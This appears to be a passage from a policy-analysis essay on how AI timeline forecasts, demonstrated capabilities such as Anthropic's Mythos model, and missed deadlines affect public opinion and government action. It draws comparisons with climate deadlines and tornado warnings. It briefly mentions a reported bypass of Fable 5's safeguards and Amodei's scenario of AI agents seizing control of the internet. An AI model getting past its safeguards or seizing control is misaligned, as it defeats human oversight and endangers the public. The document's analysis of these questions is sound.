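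The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention but didn't make people significantly more willing to act. Only about 3% of all participants signed a petition on Change.org. The demand also wasn't clearly tied to particular policies, since all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education.

When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. With about 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if all of it had lasted, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size. An American presidential election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys.

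None of the statements tested the effect of a date, so the study can't show that a closer date changes opinion. It does suggest that a political argument that offers a remedy can move opinion more than a date does, at least briefly. The comparison with Menon and Zhang is loose because their groups were much smaller. On a yes-or-no question, they would have had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a 6.7-point effect.

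Seeing what AI can do may also persuade people more than reading about it, since it doesn't require them to trust a forecaster. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

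Climate campaigners have faced a similar problem, because much of the damage they warn about is decades away or in other countries. Menon and Zhang describe their result as part of a larger body of research on risk, in which making people feel closer to a danger does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

### Support for rules is already high

Polls show widespread concern about AI. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (cited by Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

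Majorities also support rules for AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from online panels, found that 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they can control it. Support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

Those answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was safety standards, a far larger difference than any message produced in the experiments above. An advocate who cites the 63% as public demand for a ban leaves out that respondents preferred safety standards.

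High support also leaves less room for a forecast to raise it. In 2023, two years before *AI 2027* came out, Sentience Institute found 63% support for banning smarter-than-human AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the public backed worker retraining, a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Menon and Zhang's study included two of these policies.

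Campaigners have had more trouble making AI a priority. The survey of forecasters described earlier found that hardly any Americans named technology as the country's main problem in 2025. Forecasts that dangerous capabilities will arrive soon might make AI a higher priority for people without changing how many favour regulation. Menon and Zhang's experiment could not have detected such a change, because it asked whether people supported policies, not how they ranked AI against prices, health care or immigration.

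Age differences also count against the idea that people worry more about AI the more it will affect them personally. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Yet young people have the most working years ahead of them and will probably live with AI for longest. Older people may worry about their grandchildren or be warier of new technology.

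### Separating forecasts from events

Sentience Institute found that Americans were significantly more concerned about AI in 2023 than in 2021. Forecasts may have contributed, but ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and millions of people used it without reading a forecast.

New AI systems can also shorten forecasts and increase public concern at the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward in April 2026 partly because models had improved, and those same models were in the news. July's attack on Hugging Face gave people another reason to worry. Public concern may also affect which forecasts get published, since editors have more reason to run alarming ones when readers are already anxious.

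The AI Futures Project's revisions offer a rough check on whether forecasts drive public concern. If they do, a monthly poll that always asked the same question might show concern dipping after the project lengthened its timelines in the winter of 2025–26 and rising after it shortened them in April. But a rise in spring would be hard to interpret because new models arrived at the same time, and most Americans had probably never heard of either revision.

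In Menon and Zhang's study, the rise in concern across the dated groups may have come from the experts' warning about many professions rather than from any particular year. A better experiment would give every group the same description of a dangerous capability, from the same source, and change only the date, with one group seeing no date. People would have to be randomly assigned to these groups to separate the effect of the date from other influences.

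The researchers would then ask whether participants believed the date, how they ranked AI against other problems, and which safety rules they supported. They would also record whether participants took an action, such as writing to a representative, and survey everyone again some months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point change from 64% support, they would need about 4,000 people in each group. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June, has some of these features. It randomly assigns participants to one of three videos and measures their support for AI regulation and whether they sign up to learn new skills.

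Even a very good survey experiment would measure only how forecasts affect the people who read them in the survey. A poll of the public cannot detect any influence that *AI 2027* had on Vance.

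## Whether governments acted on forecasts or on demonstrated capabilities

A minister can act on a forecast that few voters have heard of, but it is hard to show that the forecast prompted the decision, because changes in forecasts coincide with incidents, lobbying and elections. When a company announces a record-breaking model, forecasters bring their dates forward, newspapers cover the news, lobbyists get a chance to press their case and officials worry, all within a few weeks. If a new rule follows, any of these could have caused it.

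To judge whether a forecast influenced a decision, it helps to ask who cited it, what changed, and whether the change would have happened anyway. Citations can mislead because officials may leave a forecast they took seriously out of a legal text, where a date would be easy to attack, or may cite one to support a decision they had already made.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on AI policy "in the next eighteen months", or by April 2026. This deadline was a judgement about how long governments could safely wait. It was not a timeline forecast, since the company wrote that it did not know exactly when the real dangers would arrive.

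The judgement rested mainly on test scores. On SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, the best result rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 13.5% in March 2024 and 49% in October 2024. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in less than a year, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Anthropic's testers had found that models could already help with many of the tasks involved in a cyberattack. The company said the extra help models gave with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, beyond existing software and the internet, was "relatively small" but growing quickly.

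No calculation connects these figures to the eighteen-month deadline. A straight line through the last two software scores reaches 100% in about August 2025, well before that deadline. Neither test measures hacking or weapon-making directly.

Anthropic had also made a forecast about a year earlier, warning that the most advanced models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and weapons within two to three years, or roughly between late 2025 and late 2026. The cybersecurity part has held up well, as the events of April 2026 showed. But "might pose real risks" is so vague that the company could have claimed success on much weaker evidence.

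### The law in April 2026

Anthropic had asked for simple rules that would make companies publish their safety policies and test results and give them reasons to make those policies effective. By the end of the eighteen months, governments had made some progress towards requiring companies to publish this information.

| Place | Rules for the most advanced models | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
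| California | SB 53: large developers must publish safety policies and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act: a similar transparency law | Signed in December 2025, taking effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act: makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks | Adopted in 2024, with these duties applying since August 2025 |
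| Washington | No federal law; AI companies agree to voluntary testing by the Commerce Department | In operation |

The European law can't have been a response to Anthropic's deadline, because the EU adopted it several months earlier. California's legislators had also started earlier. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, a stronger bill on catastrophic risks than the later SB 53, and the governor vetoed it a month before Anthropic published its deadline. The same senator wrote both bills. Anthropic's lobbying probably mattered more than its deadline. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says the company helped pass the laws in California and New York, and a third, SB 315, in Illinois in early 2026.

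The California and EU laws don't rely on a date either. The findings at the start of SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control without giving dates, and the preamble to the AI Act lists similar dangers in the same way. But legislators expected larger models to be more dangerous, so both laws single out models by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California and 10²⁵ in the EU.

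The federal government had done the least. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI on his first day in office. In March 2026 he unveiled a legislative framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists its topics as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but not AI-assisted hacking or weapons. This makes the federal government the most useful case for the rest of the year, because a change in its policy is unlikely to have been under way already.

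### Mythos and the April roundtable

On 7 April 2026, in the last month of the window it had set, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than nearly all people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

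Outsiders could check these claims in a way that nobody can check a forecast. Anthropic reported the three examples to the software's maintainers, who fixed them.

Anthropic didn't release Mythos to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their systems first. The main danger in April therefore came from models that other developers might build later. Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". This is a forecast, although it gives no date and concerns the spread of something that already existed. Officials who responded to Mythos were acting on both a demonstrated capability and a short-range forecast.

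Nine days later, a House of Representatives subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report on the congressman's website, describes many members as openly worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to act and "then we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire". Eric Burlison, another Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

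Frost's ten years are the only time span in the news report, and they sound like a figure of speech. Nobody in it cites a published forecast. Someone at the meeting may well have cited one, since a short news report leaves out most of what was said, but the reporter evidently found the existing model more worth mentioning than any prediction.

### The executive order

By May the White House had drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch him sign it on 21 May, then called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand.

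Explanations for the cancelled signing differed within days. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Sources quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that he "just hates regulation", and one called the order "just something doomers wanted". Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, gave most weight to a call that morning from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) added that several chief executives could not attend. When insiders disagree about why a president cancelled one event, claims about how much a forecast contributed to a policy deserve little confidence.

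Trump signed a version of the order twelve days later. The draft had invited companies to share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The final version cut this to 30 days.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no forecast. It justifies action on the grounds that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". It gives the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough for early review. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory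 licensing. Its only deadlines are for officials, and models are selected for review by their measured capability rather than by date.

Several accounts trace the order to Mythos. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) says the order stemmed from concern that such systems could threaten national security and the economy. Scripps News connects the push for government vetting to banks' growing worry about AI's ability to find software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "outsized" part in AI policy after Mythos.

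Parts of the White House's executive order on AI and cybersecurity would probably have happened without Anthropic's announcement. The leading companies already submitted models to the Commerce Department for voluntary testing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the order as largely an extension of that arrangement. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* mentions reports of months of debate inside the administration, so the debate may have begun before the announcement or very soon after it. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on Trump's side of politics had also urged him to make testing mandatory.

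There is a good case that Mythos prompted the order, but the order was a small step. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as the start of a more cautious approach, while noting that the stated aim of both documents is faster adoption of AI.

### Amodei's "undeniable" evidence

The best-known account of why policy moved in 2026 is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in the second week of June by Amodei, who had himself been trying to change policy. He wrote that people who extrapolated AI's progress strongly suspected it would reshape every area of policy within a few years, while those who looked only at what it could do at the time saw something closer to a consumer app. Most policymakers therefore saw no reason to intervene. Safety advocates settled for measures that would prepare for a later response,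 such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on jobs, which Amodei wrote "felt like all that was possible".

He argued that the evidence had become "undeniable" in the previous few months, and gave Mythos as the main example. He now wanted qualified third parties to test advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government would be able to block a model that failed. He compared this with how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

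Amodei gave a second reason for the earlier restraint, which weakens the claim that nothing more was possible. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought detailed rules would probably miss the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take, so it decided that transparency was the right goal. The transparency laws passed in 2025 gave the company roughly what it had asked for, so their modest scope does not show what a more ambitious campaign could have achieved.

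The history of SB 1047 is also evidence against Amodei's view. California's legislature passed that stronger bill in 2024, long before Mythos, and it failed only because the governor vetoed it. Some legislators were evidently ready to go beyond transparency based on warnings alone. Amodei has said he had mixed feelings about the bill.

The evidence did not turn out to be undeniable either. It had led to a voluntary scheme in Washington, and three months after the essay the president publicly denied the danger.

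The federal record supports a narrower version of Amodei's claim. The administration left catastrophic risks out of its framework in March but wrote an order about AI-enabled hacking in May, and a demonstrated capability is the most plausible reason for the difference. Amodei's essay also depends partly on prediction. He writes that if the trend linking computing power to capability lasts only a year or two longer, AI will probably amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he expects biological risks soon.

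Amodei also had a commercial interest in being believed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June and released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Mythos class, in the same week as the essay. Customers who hear a warning that a company's model has upset global cybersecurity also learn that the model is powerful.

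Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that mandatory testing would raise barriers to entry, because Anthropic already pays for such tests while the cost would fall heavily on start-ups, universities and open-source developers. According to The Decoder, the proposed rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hardly any start-up or university would meet those thresholds, which answers part of the criticism. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over large rivals that have invested less in testing.

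This is a reason to be careful with the parts of the essay that outsiders cannot check, including its account of what was politically possible. It casts less doubt on the evidence from Mythos, because the flaws were real and other people repaired them.

### The June restrictions

The government took its most forceful action of the year days after the essay. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and a more capable model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

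The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic was the company under restriction, so it had a reason to play the problem down. If its account is accurate, the government acted on a modest demonstrated capability rather than a long-range forecast.

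Anthropic's poor relations with the administration are another possible explanation, since the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests they were worried about the models themselves and not just about one company.

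The Commerce Department first let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

Officials found it easier to be strict about a specific product than about a general danger. The order that disclaimed mandatory licensing and the directive that took two leading models off the market were issued only ten days apart. The order resulted from weeks of argument about that danger, while the directive apparently followed a single report about one product.

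### From "hoax" to task force

July's attack on Hugging Face made the debate about losing control of AI less hypothetical. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published another essay calling for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months (March to September 2027), a group of AI agents like the one in July's attack might be able to seize control of the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him that weekend.

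ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump responded on the Monday by dismissing the idea of AI seizing power and wiping out humanity as "a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that might bankrupt them.

The president made his most hostile statement on the subject within two days of the year's most prominent dated forecast. This sequence doesn't show that the forecast backfired, because Amodei also cited the July attack and asked for a slowdown that Trump would have disliked whatever the reason for it. The prospect of a slowdown had also sent technology shares down that morning. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traces the posts to an argument that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley were already making. Sacks had described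 a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and the hosts of his podcast suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated operation connected to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, so opponents could attribute any warning to election politics.

Less than three weeks later, on 4 October, the president changed course and announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its members include Sacks, the defence secretary and Vice President Vance, who had read *AI 2027* the year before. They have until 1 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

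Trump's decision to form the task force had too many possible causes to attribute it to any one of them. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before. Kokotajlo had testified to the Senate four days earlier. The elections were a month away, and AI had become a political liability. A task force is an easy response to all of these pressures, since it commits the government only to a report.

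Trump's remarks in November left the matter unsettled. Early in the month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He made the second remark after the elections, when he had less reason to reassure voters, but two remarks are too few to establish a pattern.

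His condition about China, by contrast, hardly changed all year. He used it to postpone the order in May, to attack the warnings in September and to qualify his support for guardrails in November. Forecasts and incidents affected how much attention he gave to AI's dangers, but neither seems to have altered the condition, and the rivalry with China limited what he was willing to do about those dangers.

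### Two practitioners' doubts

People who work on AI policy had already noticed that forecasts had little influence on decisions. About a month after *AI 2027* appeared, Leicht wrote in *Powerless Predictions* that major forecasts had barely improved policy work, even among people who believed them. He said almost nobody was working on strategy, the step between prediction and advocacy. Forecasters published detailed accounts of the future, while campaigners kept reacting to the politics of the day.

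Leicht's examples come from 2023 and 2024. Safety advocates did not foresee that the growing economic value of AI would change governments' incentives, and the international safety summits lost their focus on safety when France became host. Advocates worked closely with one party, and the other repealed the order they had helped bring about. They also wrote laws based on computing thresholds that were becoming less precise, and he thinks this contributed to the veto of SB 1047. He argues that they could have anticipated each problem from their own forecasts. That is easier to say in hindsight, and he does not show that any particular forecast made these points clearly at the time. *AI 2027* devotes more space to what AI systems will do than to how legislators will react.

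Seifert argues in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency* that decision-makers constantly meet experts who predict a catastrophe unless somebody acts in the next two to four years. AI is one of dozens of such causes, and officials cannot respond to all of them. Their priorities come from a handful of confidants or a team of perhaps 15 to 50 people. An established team assumes that outsiders are missing something, and unless it has unusually good habits, it changes its mind only after a shock. Seifert advises offering officials help with whatever they need to get approved next week, and expressing urgency only to people one already knows well.

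Seifert argues from experience and reasoning rather than data, but the events of 2026 fit his description. Mythos was a shock, and Anthropic made itself useful by giving banks and software companies a tool for repairing their own systems. The company was already discussing the model with officials when it announced it. In May, a call from one trusted adviser apparently outweighed the work of several agencies. But Seifert's advice is of limited use to anyone who expects a dangerous capability within a year or two, because relationships take time to build.

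### Drafts that wait for an event

Leicht thinks forecasts can still be useful. In his view, AI policy moves during short windows, such as after the first major case of misuse, and advocates who have predicted the window can have a proposal and the right allies ready. A forecast may therefore have a large effect even if it changes nobody's mind in the year it appears.

Some invented numbers show why this would be easy to miss. Suppose a forecast persuades a few experts to draft a law in advance, and the chances that a legislature passes it in a given year are as follows:

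| | No draft ready | Draft ready |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 2% | 5% |
| Year with a major incident | 20% | 50% |

The draft adds three percentage points in a quiet year and thirty after an incident. If a quarter of years bring an incident, the average benefit is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 30, or just under ten points, and over three-quarters of it comes from the incident years. Someone who studied only quiet years would conclude that forecasts barely matter, while someone who studied only the year of the incident would probably give the incident all the credit, even though the law depended on both the draft and the incident.

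Earlier proposals and forecasts seem to have shaped parts of the 2026 response. Before the White House drafted its order, Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, published a proposal for the government to "kick the tires" of new models before release, and the draft order resembled it. The British AI Security Institute, which grew out of the worries of 2023, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic adopted its safety policy in 2023 because it expected dangerous capabilities later. The policy led it to expand the team that published the technical evidence about Mythos, so in that case a forecast helped to produce the demonstration.

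When officials became worried about Fable 5, they used export controls because, despite three years of warnings, no law gave them a procedure for blocking an unsafe model. Anthropic objected that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

Leicht had also predicted that when an opportunity to make policy arose, established institutions in that area would take over and safety groups would have little influence. The order gave the main tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency, and an intelligence chief leads October's task force. Forecasts may have helped to prepare the ideas, but the forecasters did not control how the government used them.

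Other uses of forecasts attract no publicity. A British department that tests its policies against the government's AI scenarios and finds a weakness can change a budget or contingency plan without announcing why. Lists of laws and executive orders would not include such changes, so the public record probably understates how much governments rely on forecasts, and nobody outside those departments can tell by how much.

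## What a missed date does to the credibility of warnings

A minister who has relied on a forecast may well remember it if the predicted year passes and the capability hasn't appeared. How much the miss damages the forecaster's reputation depends heavily on the probability the minister heard, which may be very different from the one the forecaster gave.

### How much trust a miss costs

Suppose a listener thinks it 50% likely that a forecaster is well informed. A well-informed forecaster's events happen as often as the forecast seemed to promise. The listener expects an uninformed forecaster's event to happen only 5% of the time. When the event doesn't happen, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new level of trust:

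trust after a miss = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − u)]

Suppose a listener starts with 50% trust that a forecaster is informed, and thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening by the forecast date if the forecaster is uninformed. If the listener heard a forecast of 30% and the date passes without the event, trust falls to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. If a headline had turned the same forecast into a firm date, which the listener heard as 90%, trust falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%.

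| Listener's trust, starting from 50% | Forecast heard as 30% | Forecast heard as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| After one miss | 42% | 10% |
| After two misses | 35% | 1% |
| After one hit | 86% | 95% |
| On average, if the true chance is 30% | 55% | 35% |

A forecast heard as a firm date (90%) gains nine more points of trust than one heard as 30% if the event happens, and loses 33 more if it doesn't. One miss heard as 90% damages trust more than seven misses heard as 30% do. The last row assumes that 30% was the correct probability. In that case, the forecaster on average gains trust among listeners who heard 30% and loses it among those who heard a firm date.

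An experiment on the opposite kind of surprise suggests that real listeners react much as Bayes' rule would predict, even though they don't apply it. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark gave 291 people an expert's forecast about how far lava from an erupting volcano would flow. The forecast described a 20% chance of the lava reaching a certain distance as "20% likelihood", "unlikely", or both, in either order. All the participants then learned that the lava had gone that far. The expert lost credibility in every group, but least with the number alone and most with the word alone. Adding the number in brackets after "unlikely" protected the expert's credibility much less than using the number alone. People tend to read "unlikely" as close to impossible, much as headline readers take a forecast year as close to certain.

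### Fifty years of climate predictions

Climate campaigners have been predicting catastrophe by specific dates for much longer than AI campaigners have. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 predictions of climate-related catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe, according to the university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists expressed uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, and other people in fewer than half of theirs. The predictions without uncertainty also appeared more often in web searches, so the public was more likely to see the ones that would most damage credibility if they failed.

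Rode and Fischbeck say little had changed in half a century, because the average prediction put the catastrophe about 20 years away both before and after 2000. But the average doesn't show how widely the individual predictions varied. Only 11 of them date from before 2000, and at least 37 of the 68 later ones had expired by 2020, so more than half of the later ones had horizons of 20 years or less.

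A record in which every prediction failed is also weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. Rode points out that nobody would be left to record a truly apocalyptic prediction coming true, and the sample leaves out ordinary forecasts of temperature or sea level. Fischbeck thinks forecasts usually go wrong in moving from a physical change to its human consequences, since people adapt. The two researchers inferred that the public would lose trust after each miss, but did not measure whether it did.

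### What became of "12 years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Those dates were 12 to 34 years away, and Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace the slogan "12 years" to the earliest date.

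Allen (2019), a lead author of the IPCC report, explains in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* that the best estimate was that the world had just passed 1°C of warming and was warming by a little over 0.2°C a decade. At that rate, it would reach 1.5°C around 2040. Reaching 1.5°C by 2030 would have required the world to be at 1.2°C already and warming by 0.25°C a decade, which was possible but not the central forecast.

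A reply published in The National Interest disputes this history. According to the reply, the 12 years came from a different finding, that countries must make very deep cuts in emissions by 2030 to have any chance of staying below 1.5°C. Roz Pidcock, a former head of communications for one of the IPCC's working groups, told Herr in an interview in *Stop the Clock* that 2030 had never been part of the panel's messaging. Pidcock said that coverage first presented 2030 as the deadline for halving emissions, and later as the deadline for saving the world. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used both versions within a few months.

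Asayama and colleagues argue that a deadline can backfire in several ways. Politicians under time pressure may try to extend the deadline instead of cutting emissions, for example by allowing temperatures to overshoot temporarily or by dimming sunlight artificially. Campaigners' alarm mostly reaches people who already share it and puts off the others. The effects of warming are likely to be gradual, so if the year arrives without an abrupt change, people may become cynical about climate science as a whole. *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (Axios, 2019) reports that Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist, had the opposite worry, that 12 years would sound like plenty of time.

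In the short run, the slogan seems to have worked. Asayama and colleagues themselves connect the headlines to the school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the British Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse later tested the deadline message on more than 1,000 people, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. Participants who read a news article with the deadline saw climate change as a greater threat than a control group did and supported political action more, and they showed no sign of giving up. Support for action did not rise significantly in a second group, which read an article rejecting the deadline.

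This result is more favorable to dates than the one Menon and Zhang found for AI and jobs. However, Kohl and Stenhouse's control group read no article, so some of the effect may come simply from reading about climate change. Their participants also answered years before 2030, and nobody can yet measure what happens to trust after that date.

Other climate deadlines have already passed. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in Nature that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted that their three-year deadline had expired. In 2022 the IPCC reported that emissions had to peak by 2025 to keep 1.5°C within reach. A reader who compared the two statements would have seen the deadline move from 2020 to 2025.

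Few people seem to keep track of the dates given in warnings. In *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, Kenny and Geese (2025) asked 100 British MPs in autumn 2023 when emissions had to peak, offering six dates from 2025 to 2050. Just under 15% chose 2025, slightly fewer than random picking would produce, and about a third chose 2040 or later. The 2025 date had been in headlines across the press, and it fell roughly a year after those MPs' term ended.

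A missed date can't reduce trust much if hardly anyone remembers it. But critics have more reason than most people to remember, as Marcus did when the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their median forecasts.

### Tornado warnings

Research on tornadoes provides more evidence, because American forecasters issue warnings often and each one is checked for accuracy. About three-quarters are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

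*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The paper also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size, so the weather service could not save lives simply by issuing warnings more or less readily, because the loss from one effect would roughly cancel the gain from the other.

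Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people in warned counties within a month of each event for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). Residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimated that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

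Yet these residents hardly noticed the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The number of false alarms people thought they had experienced did not predict how they responded to warnings. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who don't notice them. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about their result. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some way the researchers did not measure.

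Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, then found no such effect. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and matched the answers to five years of county records. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported taking shelter or collecting supplies. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report doing so. Asked how they would respond to a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen next time, and 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. Respondents expected to feel mostly relief and gratitude.

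These survey answers are self-reported, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. On average, about 87% of warnings in participants' counties were false, and in about 30% of cases all of them were. Because so few counties had reliable warnings, any effect of false alarms would have been harder to detect. False alarms probably do some harm, but the research gives no reason to expect the public to stop listening after a few.

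This offers AI forecasters only limited comfort. People in tornado country see real tornadoes as well as false alarms, and taking shelter takes half an hour. An AI forecaster may ask for a law that costs an industry billions, which gives the people who would pay a strong motive to point to any miss. The weather service is also a single source with a long record, whereas politicians tend to treat AI "doomers" as one group, so a careful forecaster can lose trust because someone else gave a firm date and missed it.

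### The "cried wolf" argument about AI rules

Leicht (2024) applied the fable to AI policy in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published in December, some months before the doubts about forecasts described earlier. Leicht argues that campaigners who want strict rules for technology that does not yet exist have to describe it vividly. Their documents usually say that any one danger is unlikely, but that qualification gets lost in hurried meetings and press coverage. People remember the worst scenarios, most of which do not come true. When the campaigners return with better evidence of a closer danger, decision-makers are less likely to believe them because they remember the earlier warning.

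Leicht's example is AI-assisted work on pathogens. It made the danger tangible and left some officials with a stronger sense of urgency than the evidence supported. When later studies suggested that the current biological risk was limited, the groups that had relied on the example lost credibility. Leicht adds that rules against future dangers burden people now, while the benefits come later or not at all, so opponents can organise before anyone has a reason to defend the rules.

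The mechanism is plausible and closely fits the Bayesian example, since a listener who hears an unlikely danger as imminent is like one who hears a 30% forecast as 90%. But the evidence for it is weak, because Leicht does not name the officials and outsiders can't easily check a loss of credibility in private meetings.

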